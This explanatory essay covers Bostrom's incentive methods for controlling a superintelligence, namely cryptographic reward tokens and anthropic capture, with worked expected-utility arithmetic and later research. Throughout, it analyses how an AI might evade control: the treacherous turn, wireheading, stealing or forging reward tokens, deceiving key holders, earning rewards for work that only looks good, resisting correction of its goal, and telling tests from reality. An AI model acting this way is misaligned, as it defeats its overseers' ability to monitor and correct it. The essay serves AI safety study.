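# Cryptographic reward tokens and anthropic capture in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

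## The problem the two ideas were meant to solve

Cryptographic reward tokens and anthropic capture are two proposals for getting a superintelligent AI to cooperate with the people who built it. In the first, the builders reward the AI with secret numbers that they have designed it to want. In the second, the AI behaves well because it suspects that it lives in a computer simulation whose makers reward good behaviour. Both appear in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass humans in nearly every intellectual field. They are sketches of a few paragraphs each, not engineering designs, and they make sense only as responses to the problem that the rest of the chapter describes.

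### The control problem

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014, gives the example of a buyer who sends an agent to look for a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent viewed, and the agent, who won't live in the house, mostly wants the fee.

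Bostrom finds two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is an ordinary one between the sponsor who pays for the project and the programmers who carry it out. It arises mostly during development, and managers have familiar tools for it, such as background checks, version control and independent auditors. The second is between the project and the superintelligent AI, whose makers need to ensure that it acts as they intend. Bostrom calls this the control problem and thinks it needs new techniques.

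Part of the difficulty is that an intelligent agent need not have good intentions. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In chapter 7 Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. He usually describes such an agent by its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. Survival, computing power and raw materials raise expected utility under a great many utility functions, so a paperclip maker has reasons to seize resources even though nobody designed it to want power.

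Bostrom thinks a project cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe by testing it on a small scale and extending its use if nothing goes wrong. Engineers use this method for most technologies, but a superintelligence could plan around the tests. While the AI is weak, it has reason to behave well whatever its goals, because good behaviour wins its makers' trust. Once it is strong, it no longer needs that trust and may stop behaving well. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the AI will behave later, and its makers must have a control method in place before it becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, the AI may have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to take over the world, and its makers will not get a second attempt.

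### Two families of methods

Bostrom sorts the possible answers into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do or achieve, whatever it wants, while motivation selection shapes which things it wants for their own sake.

Three of the four capability controls are boxing, stunting and tripwires. Boxing confines the AI physically and restricts the messages it can send. Stunting limits its speed, memory or data. Tripwires are hidden checks that switch the system off when they detect something dangerous. There are also four motivation methods. Makers can specify the AI's goals or rules directly, or give it the goal of limiting its own activities. They can have it work out its values indirectly, for instance by asking what people would want after long reflection. Or they can start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and enhance it.

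Both proposals are incentive methods, the remaining type of capability control. Incentive methods place an AI in a situation where cooperating serves its goals better than rebelling. They do not rely on confining the AI or shutting it down. If they work, the AI could misbehave but calculates that doing so would not benefit it.

### A foundation held in check by law

Bostrom introduces incentives with the example of a billionaire who puts her fortune into a charitable foundation, which may end up more powerful than she is. She writes its purpose into the articles of incorporation and fills the board with people who share her cause. Those steps correspond to motivation selection, since they shape what the foundation pursues. If they fail and the board has other aims, the foundation is still constrained by the courts, regulators, employees and outside partners it deals with. It has reason to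 obey the law, because the authorities could fine it or close it, and to offer decent pay, because its staff could leave.

Bostrom uses the term social integration for the idea that the same pressures might restrain a superintelligence. His main objection is that this presupposes a balance of power. A fine deters an organisation because the state can make it pay, but no court could enforce a judgment against an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, and no trading partner could harm it by refusing to trade. If one project pulls far ahead of the others during a rapid rise in machine intelligence, the method fails just when the AI's makers need it.

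Several AIs of similar strength might restrain one another, but Bostrom doubts this would happen by itself unless their capabilities rose slowly. Rival projects might have to synchronise their progress deliberately so that none pulled far ahead. Even then, the sponsor would lose a good deal, because an AI that cannot conquer the world will still use what influence it has to pursue its own final goal. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire who lets a random word generator choose her foundation's mission, which wastes the money even though the foundation threatens nobody.

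Bostrom distinguishes this from the idea that an AI living among people would come to share their values, as children do. Humans pick up new final goals from the people around them, but an agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to prevent any change in that goal, since a later self with a different goal would make fewer of them. Someone would have to design the AI to learn values as humans do, and that would again be motivation selection.

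### What it would cost to pay an AI

Bostrom next considers having the project, rather than society, reward the AI. The AI's makers monitor it, and people or an automatic process evaluate its conduct. The AI knows that a good evaluation will bring about something it wants and that a bad one will not. The makers still have to decide what to use as the reward.

The obvious incentive to offer an AI is a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training software, a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. If an AI's final goal is to maximise that number, then once it is powerful enough it no longer needs to please its trainers, because it can take over the reward mechanism and hold the number at its maximum. Tampering with one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward is called wireheading. Bostrom tentatively traces the word to the science-fiction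 writer Larry Niven, and its background to experiments in which scientists stimulated animals' brains. He warns in chapter 8 that a wireheaded AI could still be dangerous, because it could turn everything within reach into backup systems and defences against even remote threats to its signal.

Developers who do not know the AI's final goal could offer it something useful for almost any goal, such as computing power or materials. But they would have to offer more than the AI expects to gain by escaping, which for some AIs is an enormous amount.

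Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's utility is proportional to its share of the reachable universe, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. The AI believes an escape attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it total control and will otherwise leave it with nothing. The attempt then has an expected utility of one millionth. To keep the AI at work, its makers must offer it a guaranteed share of more than a millionth of the reachable universe, which is far more than any project on a single planet owns. Better safeguards reduce the required share in proportion to the chance of success, but not by enough. Even if that chance were one in a trillion, the makers would still have to offer the AI a great many stars.

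Bostrom writes that an AI with unknown motives might take extreme risks for a small chance of gaining a large part of the universe, and that it could take a very large reward to outweigh that chance. In a note, he adds that the approach looks somewhat more promising for an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, if its makers believe that its motives are human-like, since most people would not risk a comfortable life for a one-in-a-million chance of owning the galaxy.

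It takes little to satisfy them because they are risk-averse in resources. They value each further unit less than the one before, so a sure small gain can be better for them than a gamble on a huge one. Suppose the AI had a preference of this kind, and a single warehouse of computers brought it nine tenths of the way to its maximum utility. It would then prefer a guaranteed warehouse to any escape plan with less than a nine-in-ten chance of success, and a project can afford a warehouse. A utility function is bounded if its values can never exceed a fixed maximum, but a bound is not enough here, since the first AI had one too. The AI's goal must also be resource-satiable, meaning that a small amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely.

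### Changing the price by changing the goal

Both proposals depend on this change in what the AI wants. With cryptographic reward tokens, the makers give the AI a desire for secret numbers that they can easily hand over and that it cannot obtain by tampering with its own mind. Anthropic capture relies on rewards that the AI imagines simulators might give, and these rewards mainly influence an AI with modest goals. Each proposal uses capability control to provide the incentive and motivation selection to provide the goal that makes it practical.

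Danaher complained in his summary for IEET that the label "incentive method" confused him, because such methods seem to overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom gives a fair answer for social integration in a note. Fines and lost partners don't change an agent's final goals. They only put certain outcomes out of its reach, above all cheating and keeping the profit. Danaher's own comparison, raising a child to be moral, doesn't fit this distinction neatly, since good upbringing changes what the child cares about. The tokens, however, do overlap with motivation selection, as Bostrom acknowledges when he presents them as a refinement of the idea of combining an incentive with a chosen final goal.

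The combination gives up part of the appeal of an incentive, which is that it should work on an AI whose goals its makers failed to set. Because the scheme begins by giving the AI a particular final goal, the makers must know how to install one, and it must stay the same as the AI grows more capable. They do avoid the harder task of writing down everything human beings value. The case for the tokens depends on a wish for certain numbers being much simpler to specify than a wish for human flourishing.

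### The simulation argument

Understanding anthropic capture also requires knowing the simulation hypothesis, which is that the world one perceives is a computer simulation. Bostrom published the best-known argument bearing on this hypothesis in 2003, and people often confuse the two.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates the argument as a claim that at least one of three propositions is true: (1) humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of vast technological power; (2) posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own evolutionary history; or (3) we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If civilisations reach that stage and run many such simulations, then simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Nobody in either group can tell from the inside which group they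 are in, but if they all guessed that they were simulated, nearly all of them would be right.

Someone can accept all this and still reject the hypothesis by holding that one of the first two propositions is true. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, partly because a figure would suggest more precision than he has. He thinks the hypothesis should change little in daily life, but he finds it plausible that such considerations matter for superintelligence, partly because they may affect what the machine chooses to do. Anthropic capture is one example, in which an AI cooperates because it may be in a simulation that rewards cooperation.

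### How much weight Bostrom gives them

*Superintelligence* covers both ideas briefly, in a chapter of about seventeen pages. The token scheme and Bostrom's objections to it fill about a page, and anthropic capture is confined to Box 8 and a few endnotes. Page numbers vary by edition. The discussion of incentive methods runs from page 131 to page 135 in one edition and starts on page 160 in another.

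Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom summarizes all eight methods in Table 10. Under incentive methods he puts social integration first and lists reward tokens as "another variation", with the word "cryptographic" in brackets. He then adds anthropic capture, which he calls "a very important possibility" but one that involves "esoteric considerations". He doesn't rank the eight from best to worst, because some combine well, others exclude one another, and even a weak method may be worth having if it is easy to add. He does favor one family of methods over the other, however. He opens chapter 12 by describing capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, and spends that chapter on ways of giving an AI values.

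In note 17, at the end of Box 8, Bostrom writes that further esoteric considerations may bear on the matter, that nobody has fully analysed what they imply, and that they may turn out to be crucial. But calling the topic "very important" is not a recommendation to start with it. He thinks people are unlikely to work out what these considerations mean in practice without first making progress on the more mundane questions that fill most of the book.

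Bostrom has kept to that order. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on how soon to launch such a machine, Bostrom (2026) separates "mundane" considerations from "arcane" ones. The arcane ones include simulation theory, anthropics (the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence and position), aliens, and trade between superintelligences. He calls them relevant and important but harder to deal with, and leaves them out of his calculations.

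## How cryptographic reward tokens would work, and where they fail

Bostrom starts with a simpler case before introducing the tokens. Suppose an AI's only final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a command bunker. The button need not do anything and could be a lump of Play-Doh, because the AI objects to the pressing itself, not its results. The AI doesn't need to be able to find out whether anyone has pressed the button. Its makers control the AI as long as it believes the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves them than if it rebels.

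This removes the pricing problem, since leaving a lump of clay alone takes no resources. But the makers would have to define, for a mind much smarter than their own, exactly which object is the button and what counts as pressing it. The AI might also decide to protect the button by force. If it took over the world, it could bury the bunker in concrete, and might think that safer than trusting people not to touch the button.

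### Secret numbers

In Bostrom's refinement, secret numbers called cryptographic reward tokens (unrelated to cryptocurrency) replace the reward button. Before building the AI, its makers generate the numbers along with ciphers that the numbers unlock. They write the ciphers into the AI's motivation system, design the AI to value receiving the numbers for their own sake, and lock the numbers away. While the AI cooperates, the operators hand over numbers at a steady rate. If the AI tries to seize the remaining numbers, the operators quickly destroy those numbers.

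One way to do this is with a hash function, which turns any number into a short scrambled fingerprint that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. The makers could pick a random number 256 binary digits long, compute its fingerprint and write only the fingerprint into the AI's goal. The AI could then instantly check any number they offered, but to find the right one unaided it would have to search about 10^77 candidates. The tokens' main advantage over the button is that conquering the world would not help the AI if the only copy of the number no longer existed.

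Although the AI could still rewire itself to believe that it had received a token, Bostrom argues in note 13 that it would have no reason to. An agent judges a plan by its current goal, and falsely believing it has a token would not achieve the goal of having one. An AI that wanted to believe it had tokens would have a reason to rewire itself, because doing so would give it that belief. The defence against wireheading therefore depends on the makers giving the AI the intended goal. If they accidentally produced an AI that wants its checking routine to report a match, it could rewrite the routine.

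### Shulman's argument from risk aversion

Bostrom credits the tokens to Carl Shulman in note 11. They grew out of a broader argument about when an AI would rather trade than fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. The lower such an AI's chance of winning, the more attractive cooperation becomes relative to conflict. He suggests that if people cannot build robustly safe AIs, they might still reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy and by making credible commitments to them.

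Shulman goes further in his 2011 conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. He argues that, with few exceptions, very different goals lead to risk aversion about resources, and that designers could strengthen this tendency. He also gives a reason for choosing an artificial goal. If people securely control whatever satisfies the AI, its obedience depends little on what its goal is, so they can pick one that is easy to engineer. The tokens are an extreme case of such a goal.

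Anna Salamon presented the idea in a talk, describing it as joint work with Shulman and mostly his. In her example, a boxed AI that tries to escape has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down by its makers. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon then imagines AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a limit. If the limit is small, the goal is resource-satiable. If the limit is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI will gamble. If the limit is vastly larger than that, the AI may become cautious again, because its best hope is then undiscovered physics that gives access to far more resources, and it doesn't need the whole universe to run experiments.

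Neither the abstract nor the talk mentions cryptographic tokens, but Salamon names two limits that apply to them. People may break their promises or be unable to keep them, and trade is possible only while the AI's chance of escaping is lower than its chance of receiving what it was promised.

### The arithmetic of the reward stream

Bostrom gives the AI a bounded utility function. The first token brings it 99% of the way to its maximum, the second adds 99% of what remains, and so on. If the maximum is 1, then *n* tokens are worth

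U(n) = 1 − 0.01^n,

which is 0.99 for one token, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999 for three. All the tokens after the next one, however many there are, add up to only 1% of the utility still available. The AI therefore has little reason to endanger the next token for the sake of a huge number later.

Bostrom supposes that defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token, while cooperating keeps the risk below 1%. He concludes that the AI would always cooperate, which is correct if losing one token ends the stream. Defection is then worth at most 0.98 of the remaining utility, even if success brings every token in the store. Cooperation gives the AI at least a 99% chance of a token worth 99% of the remaining utility, or 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of it. Including the later tokens that a cooperative AI would receive raises the value of cooperation to about 0.9899.

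The conclusion can fail if a later token makes up for a lost one. Suppose the operators punish an attempted theft by cancelling a single token and then resume payment. Suppose the AI also thinks that if a token fails to arrive while it is cooperating, the cause will be a disaster that ends payment for good. Cooperation is still worth 0.9899. Defection now gives a 98% chance of the whole store and a 2% chance of losing one token and carrying on as before, so it is worth 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9899, or about 0.9998. The AI therefore defects, even though both of Bostrom's conditions hold.

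This happens because the AI counts tokens and ignores dates, so it loses nothing by waiting. Salamon had considered an AI that discounts by time instead. It would care so much about the next second's reward that it would never plan an escape lasting several seconds. She worried that it would tamper with its clock or, given a more robust notion of time, try to invent a time machine. Counting tokens avoids relying on a clock but lets the AI wait. The makers could fix this by giving each numbered token a set value, 0.99 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, whatever happens to the others. Later tokens then can't make up for the loss of the first, and defection is worth at most 0.9802. The makers could also destroy the whole store after any attempt at theft, but they would then have nothing left to offer the AI.

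No choice of token values helps if the AI trusts itself to steal the tokens more than it trusts its operators to deliver them. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will deliver the next token, that a failure would end the stream, and that it has a 95% chance of stealing the whole store. Cooperation is then worth at most 90% of the maximum utility, and theft about 95%.

### Trusting the operators and guarding the keys

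Bostrom thinks an AI could reasonably doubt that it will get its tokens. The operators might change their minds, demand more for the same reward, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become incapacitated. Salamon replies that people find it easier to keep small promises that they can fulfil quickly. Tokens suit this well, since handing over a number takes no resources and the operators save nothing by withholding it. This removes stinginess as a reason to break the promise, but the AI could still lose its tokens because of war, bankruptcy or a decision to replace it with a newer AI.

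Theft is the harder problem. Bostrom thinks even a boxed superintelligence would be a formidable opponent, and that one outside a box might take over a human-run reward mechanism with almost no effort. The threat to destroy the keys works only if the people guarding them notice the attack in time and the AI has not already deceived or coerced them. They could divide each key among several holders. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes this approach for internet security, with three of five providers needed to reconstruct a key. Dividing the keys would make theft harder, but it would also create more ways for honest delivery to fail, and under Bostrom's figures the chance of such a failure must stay below 1%.

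### Work that people cannot judge

The operators must also be able to tell whether the AI has served their interests. If they cannot, the AI can earn tokens for work that only looks good. Bostrom raises this objection briefly and returns to it in later chapters. The operators could delay the reward until people can evaluate the work, or investigate a random sample in depth. But a delay gives the operators more time to fail, and an audit deters bad work only if the auditors can recognise it.

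### Endless checking

An AI with a bounded goal may keep acquiring resources after it has met the goal. In chapter 8, Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make a fixed number of paperclips and continues after making them because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. A token-seeking AI could have the same problem. With three tokens it has 0.999999 of its maximum utility, and a fourth would add less than a millionth. But if it thinks there is a one-in-100,000 chance that all three are fakes, resolving that doubt could be worth about ten times as much as a fourth token.

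A fourth token would largely settle this worry, because it would count as the first if the others were fakes, so the AI would still want to earn it. But no number of new tokens could settle a doubt about the AI's memory or the checking procedure, and the AI might use all the resources it could get to investigate those. If the operators noticed, they could withhold tokens from it.

### Breaking the code

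In note 12, Bostrom concedes that it is hard to make a cipher certain to withstand a superintelligence. His first examples need no new mathematics. Traces of the secret numbers might remain in someone's brain or in the fine structure of the machine that generated them. If a program generated them from a shorter number, called a seed, the AI might discover the seed. It might also build large quantum computers or find new physics. Quantum search would reduce 2^256 guesses to about 2^128 steps. The makers could offset that with longer tokens, but they can't prepare for unknown physics.

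The design itself also has a weakness. To want a particular number that it has not seen, the AI must have a test that distinguishes the right number from wrong ones, and it can study that test for as long as it likes. If the makers kept the test to themselves, the AI would have to trust them that a token was genuine, or want "whatever is written on the paper in the vault", which brings back the problem with the button.

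The scheme therefore needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody has proved that any function now in use is one-way, or even that such functions exist. The question is tied to P versus NP, the open problem of whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. If they can (P = NP), an AI able to check a token quickly could, in theory, also find one efficiently. A proof that they cannot (P ≠ NP) would not be enough to protect the tokens, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in most randomly chosen ones. Self-Aware Systems (2009), the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, suggests more broadly that if P ≠ NP, posing problems is easier than solving them, which may allow some weaker beings to coexist with stronger ones.

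In October 2026, an AI result from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the assumptions in this area. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true, takes time of at least 2^(cn) for formulas with *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed positive number. OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). The result is relevant because one can write a token test as a formula whose solution is the token, but it threatens no actual token. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the new exponent is about 97% of *n* for a formula with a million variables. A formula for a standard hash function has many thousands of variables, so this method would be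 far slower than guessing all 2^256 possible tokens. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the leading practical method. In December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he told new readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

The season's results in cryptography itself mostly concern public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel. Anthropic published an algorithm that could in theory attack structured lattices, the mathematics behind much of the encryption meant to survive quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, points out that the algorithm would need a quantum computer far better than any in existence. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, other, unpublished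 discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to urge a move to newer encryption. Parekh (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal* a joint statement by government agencies that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

Tokens do not need public-key encryption, so they could still work in what the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named Minicrypt, a possible world in which one-way functions exist but strangers cannot agree on secrets in public. AI Frontiers gives a good reason to expect that one-way functions, at least, will remain secure. There are countless ways to scramble a number thoroughly, and a single trick is unlikely to reverse them all, whereas public-key systems depend on a few highly structured operations. Ben-Sasson also thinks hash functions give AI fewer patterns to exploit, though he has a stake in this as co-inventor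 of a proof system that uses them.

Ben-Sasson also advises building systems that can switch algorithms when one fails, and this advice should worry a token designer more. A bank can replace a broken cipher, but a token-seeking AI's cipher would be part of its final goal, and an AI that had just learned to make its own tokens would have strong reason to resist a correction. The designers could build each token from several numbers, each with a different kind of test, so that the AI would have to break them all. But they would still be betting at the outset that an AI better at mathematics than they are would never discover how to do so.

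### From tokens to risk-averse AIs

The closest current successor to the scheme drops the codes and keeps the shape of the utility function. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that companies train AIs to value wealth *w* according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where a larger *a* means stronger risk aversion. Bostrom's formula has the same form, because 1 − 0.01^n equals 1 − e^(−an) when *a* is ln 100, or about 4.6 per token. In their main example *a* is 0.01 per dollar, so about $461 does for their AI what one token does for Bostrom's.

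That AI believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and will otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. It prefers cooperation once the offer reaches about $394. With yearly discounting of 10%, that comes to a wage of around ten cents a day. In general, if *p* is the chance of payment and *q* the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed

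(1/a) × ln(p / (p − q)).

This has a solution only when *p* is greater than *q*, which is Salamon's condition for trade. With Bostrom's figures of 99% for payment and 98% for successful defection, the required offer is about $459.50, just under the value of one token. This is the same narrow margin as between 0.9801 and 0.98.

Too much risk aversion can be harmful, because an AI with a much higher *a* would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a probability of 51%. And no value of *a* restrains an AI that is surer of winning than of getting paid. Forethought accepts this and aims at earlier, weaker systems, which people could pay to reveal their true goals or to help align their successors. This is a less ambitious goal than solving the control problem as Bostrom posed it. A reader's comment below the newsletter version adds that such AIs might give no warning, because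 they would rebel only once nobody could stop them.

The notes to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* cite Shulman's 2010 paper and the pages of *Superintelligence* that contain the token scheme, but the paper doesn't mention the tokens. It considers paying AIs in "points", a score that people control, but rejects the idea because an AI that learned to want points might also want paperclips enough to gamble on a takeover. This is a serious objection to tokens too, since Bostrom's arithmetic assumes that the AI wants only tokens. Forethought would instead pay in money or computing time, which are useful for almost any goal. It hopes that training an AI to be cautious with resources will make it cautious about whatever it ultimately wants.

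Developers would therefore train a general attitude, without having to install one exact goal. They could offer an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and reinforce the cautious answer. But caution learned over small sums might not carry over to a chance at world domination. Forethought reports that in early experiments on language models, caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested twelve written descriptions of a risk-averse character against three controls and found that, as a side effect, the models came to prefer short-term rewards more. Its ethics statement warns against using such training as a safety layer until researchers understand the connection.

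Any of these deals also requires the AI to believe the offer. Forethought surveys recent proposals for making offers credible, including promises by individuals (Carlo Attubato, 2025), company policies on honesty towards AIs (Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, 2026), and legal rights for AIs to own property and make contracts. It recommends that developers pay what they promise, build up a record of doing so, and set aside a channel that is never used for fake offers. The main obstacle is that developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it may have no way of knowing whether its bank balance is real. Tokens would have an advantage here, because an AI could verify each one by calculation as soon as it arrived, though it would still have to trust that the next one would come.

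## How anthropic capture would work, and where it fails

The token scheme stops working once an AI can steal or forge the tokens. Anthropic capture could in principle restrain an AI that nobody on Earth can stop, because the AI would be held back by the possibility that someone exists outside its world. The name comes from anthropics and does not mean the restraint favours humans.

The argument in Box 8 of *Superintelligence* has four premises:

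1. The AI cannot rule out that its world is a simulation.
2. It gives that possibility a substantial probability.
3. Its final goal is resource-satiable, so it can do about as well in a simulated world as in a real one.
4. It believes that most simulated worlds matching its observations reward an AI for cooperating with its makers and not for trying to escape.

If all four hold, an AI that could take over the world, and would get more of what it wants by doing so, may still choose not to try, even if no simulator exists. Bostrom suggests that a line in the sand might then restrain the AI better than a thick steel door.

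The second premise depends on how much computing power the simulations would need. An early superintelligence uses a small part of one planet's resources, so a civilisation that had spread across galaxies could simulate vast numbers of them with a tiny fraction of its computing power. If one in a hundred of the worlds that build a superintelligence became such a civilisation, and each of those simulated a thousand early AIs, there would be ten simulated early AIs for every real one. An AI that could not tell which kind it was should then think it 91% likely that it was simulated.

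Bostrom takes the general reasoning from his simulation argument. An AI may have more reason than a person to accept it, according to one participant in *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 session of an online reading group on the book. The participant argued that an AI knows it is a program that could run on other hardware, whereas people are unsure whether a computer could produce their consciousness. An AI may also already know how to build a simulated world, and may be able to judge whether advanced civilisations would choose to run such worlds.

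### Two AIs with the same doubt

An AI's response to this doubt depends on its values, and Bostrom cites Shulman's 2010 paper on this point. Bostrom compares two AIs, and some invented numbers show why they behave differently.

The first AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. Suppose it could make 10^30 of them by taking over if its world is real, or 10^6 by cooperating if it is in a simulation, and none otherwise. Even if it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, it expects 10^28 paperclips from a takeover and about 10^6 from cooperation. It would cooperate only if it put the chance that its world was real below about one in 10^24, and otherwise it would act as if it were certain that its world was real.

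Bostrom argues in note 16 that the real world would have more resources than a simulated one. Any computation inside a simulation also runs on the simulators' computer, so the real world has at least that much computing power. It probably also has other resources that the simulators keep for themselves. He admits that this is not a proof, because universes that contain simulations might be so rich that simulated civilisations have more resources, on average, than unsimulated ones.

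The second AI wants only 45 virtual paperclips. Reward tokens would work equally well as a goal, since an AI can check a number in a simulated world just as it can in a real one. The numbers below, again invented, are the AI's chances of getting what it wants.

| | If it tries to take over | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Simulation that rewards cooperation | 0.1 | 0.9 |

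Cooperating costs the AI 0.049 in the real world and gains it 0.8 in the simulation. If *s* is the probability that it is in the simulation, it cooperates when

0.8 × s > 0.049 × (1 − s),

which means when *s* is above about 5.8%. The threshold is low because the AI has little to gain from a takeover in the real world, where cooperation already gives it a 95% chance.

Many simulators might watch without interfering. A takeover works as well in their worlds as it does in reality, so for this purpose they belong in the first row of the table. The AI cooperates only if its probability of being in a simulation that rewards cooperation exceeds 5.8%. An AI that is 91% sure it is simulated, but thinks only one simulator in twenty gives such rewards, puts that probability at about 4.6% and takes over.

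Simulators who reward defiance weaken the argument more. Suppose they reverse the second row, so that rebels have a 0.9 chance and cooperators 0.1. If they are as common as simulators who reward cooperation, each policy has a 0.5 chance in a simulation. The AI's choice then depends on the real world, where it does better by taking over. A small majority of simulators who reward cooperation can be enough to make the AI cooperate again. If it thinks it 50% likely that it is in one of these two kinds of simulation, it cooperates when more than about 53% of them reward cooperation. If it thinks this only 10% likely, the required share rises to about 78%.

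### Could the AI find out?

A superintelligence might work out that its world is real. Soares (2022) makes this case in *Distinguishing test from training*, against developers who hope to keep an AI unsure whether it is still in training. Reality would be the first place the AI had seen that was big enough to explain where it and its makers came from. It would also contain far more computing power than the AI itself, which the AI could check by experiment. To hide this, the developers would have to tamper with the AI's thoughts whenever it examined the evidence, and the AI would keep getting better at noticing the tampering.

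That is a strong objection to a simulation built by the AI's own makers, but the simulators in Box 8 are much more advanced than the AI and could build a far more convincing world. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a version of anthropic capture and adds that the simulators might not need a computer. They could set aside a physical planet, let life evolve there until it built an AI, and watch with tiny robots. The AI could test the laws of physics as much as it liked without learning anything useful.

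Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that an AI perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, so in principle somebody could feed it the same stream from a simulation. In practice, they expect this to become harder the more the AI interacts with the outside world. A program that reads a list of numbers and replies with a donation amount is easy to fool, but if it can also access its owner's online bank account, the simulator needs a convincing copy of the bank. They therefore think it is more useful to ask which AIs someone could fool than whether fooling an AI is possible at all.

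Even an AI that cannot tell at first whether it is in a simulation should become more confident that it is real as it expands. Simulating an AI that controls a galaxy takes far more computation than simulating one that controls a few data centres, so the larger the AI gets, the less likely it is that anyone would simulate it. Matolcsi accepts this. He wants simulators to reward an AI only if it rewrites itself so that it can never harm humans, and does so before it is clever enough to investigate whether it is simulated. It could then stop doubting that it is real without becoming dangerous to the people on Earth.

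### What would the simulators want?

Another participant in the 2014 reading group asked why anthropic capture would be more likely than "misanthropic capture". An AI that wants to please its simulators will help humans only if the simulators want it to, and nothing in the simulation argument implies that they do.

Matolcsi answers by asking who would want to simulate Earth just as it builds its first superintelligence. The obvious candidates are that world's descendants, who might be humans with an AI that serves them or an AI that replaced them. He thinks the humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation as the AI would. If so, the first superintelligence should consider friendly simulators at least as likely as humanity, rather than a hostile AI, gaining control of the universe.

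Humanity's survival could be very unlikely. Matolcsi quotes a comment by Soares, who imagines that it depends on 75 even-odds quantum events all going the right way. The chance of that is about one in 4 × 10^22, and the few surviving branches of humanity could hardly get a single star for the others by trading everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He also sees no reason to count only the futures that start from today, rather than those that start from 200 years ago.

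Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, argues that friendly AIs would also have more reason than hostile ones to devote resources to simulations. A hostile AI might lose a millionth of its resources by sparing humanity, while a friendly AI would care about human lives above all else. Few simulators would have a comparable motive to reward rebellion. This is a decent reply to the worry about simulators who reward defiance, but a weaker one to the worry about simulators who are merely curious.

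Turchin gives an AI a 50% chance of being in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about whether it is violent towards its creators. The product is 0.5%, which he considers a minimum. The AI that wants 45 paperclips would take over at that probability. Turchin reaches the opposite conclusion because he asks for only about a millionth of the AI's resources. With a 0.5% chance of a rewarding simulation, the 45-paperclip AI would cooperate only if doing so lowered its real-world chances by less than about 0.4 percentage points.

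Simulators might plausibly reward an AI for not killing everyone, but they have a less obvious reason to reward it for obeying the company that built it, since they might be testing whether it refuses bad orders. Anthropic capture is therefore a better reason to expect humans to survive than to expect the control problem to be solved.

### Promises and messages to future AIs

In Box 8 the AI develops its doubts by itself. Other writers have tried to encourage such doubts, and Matolcsi traces the idea of encouraging them to a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007.

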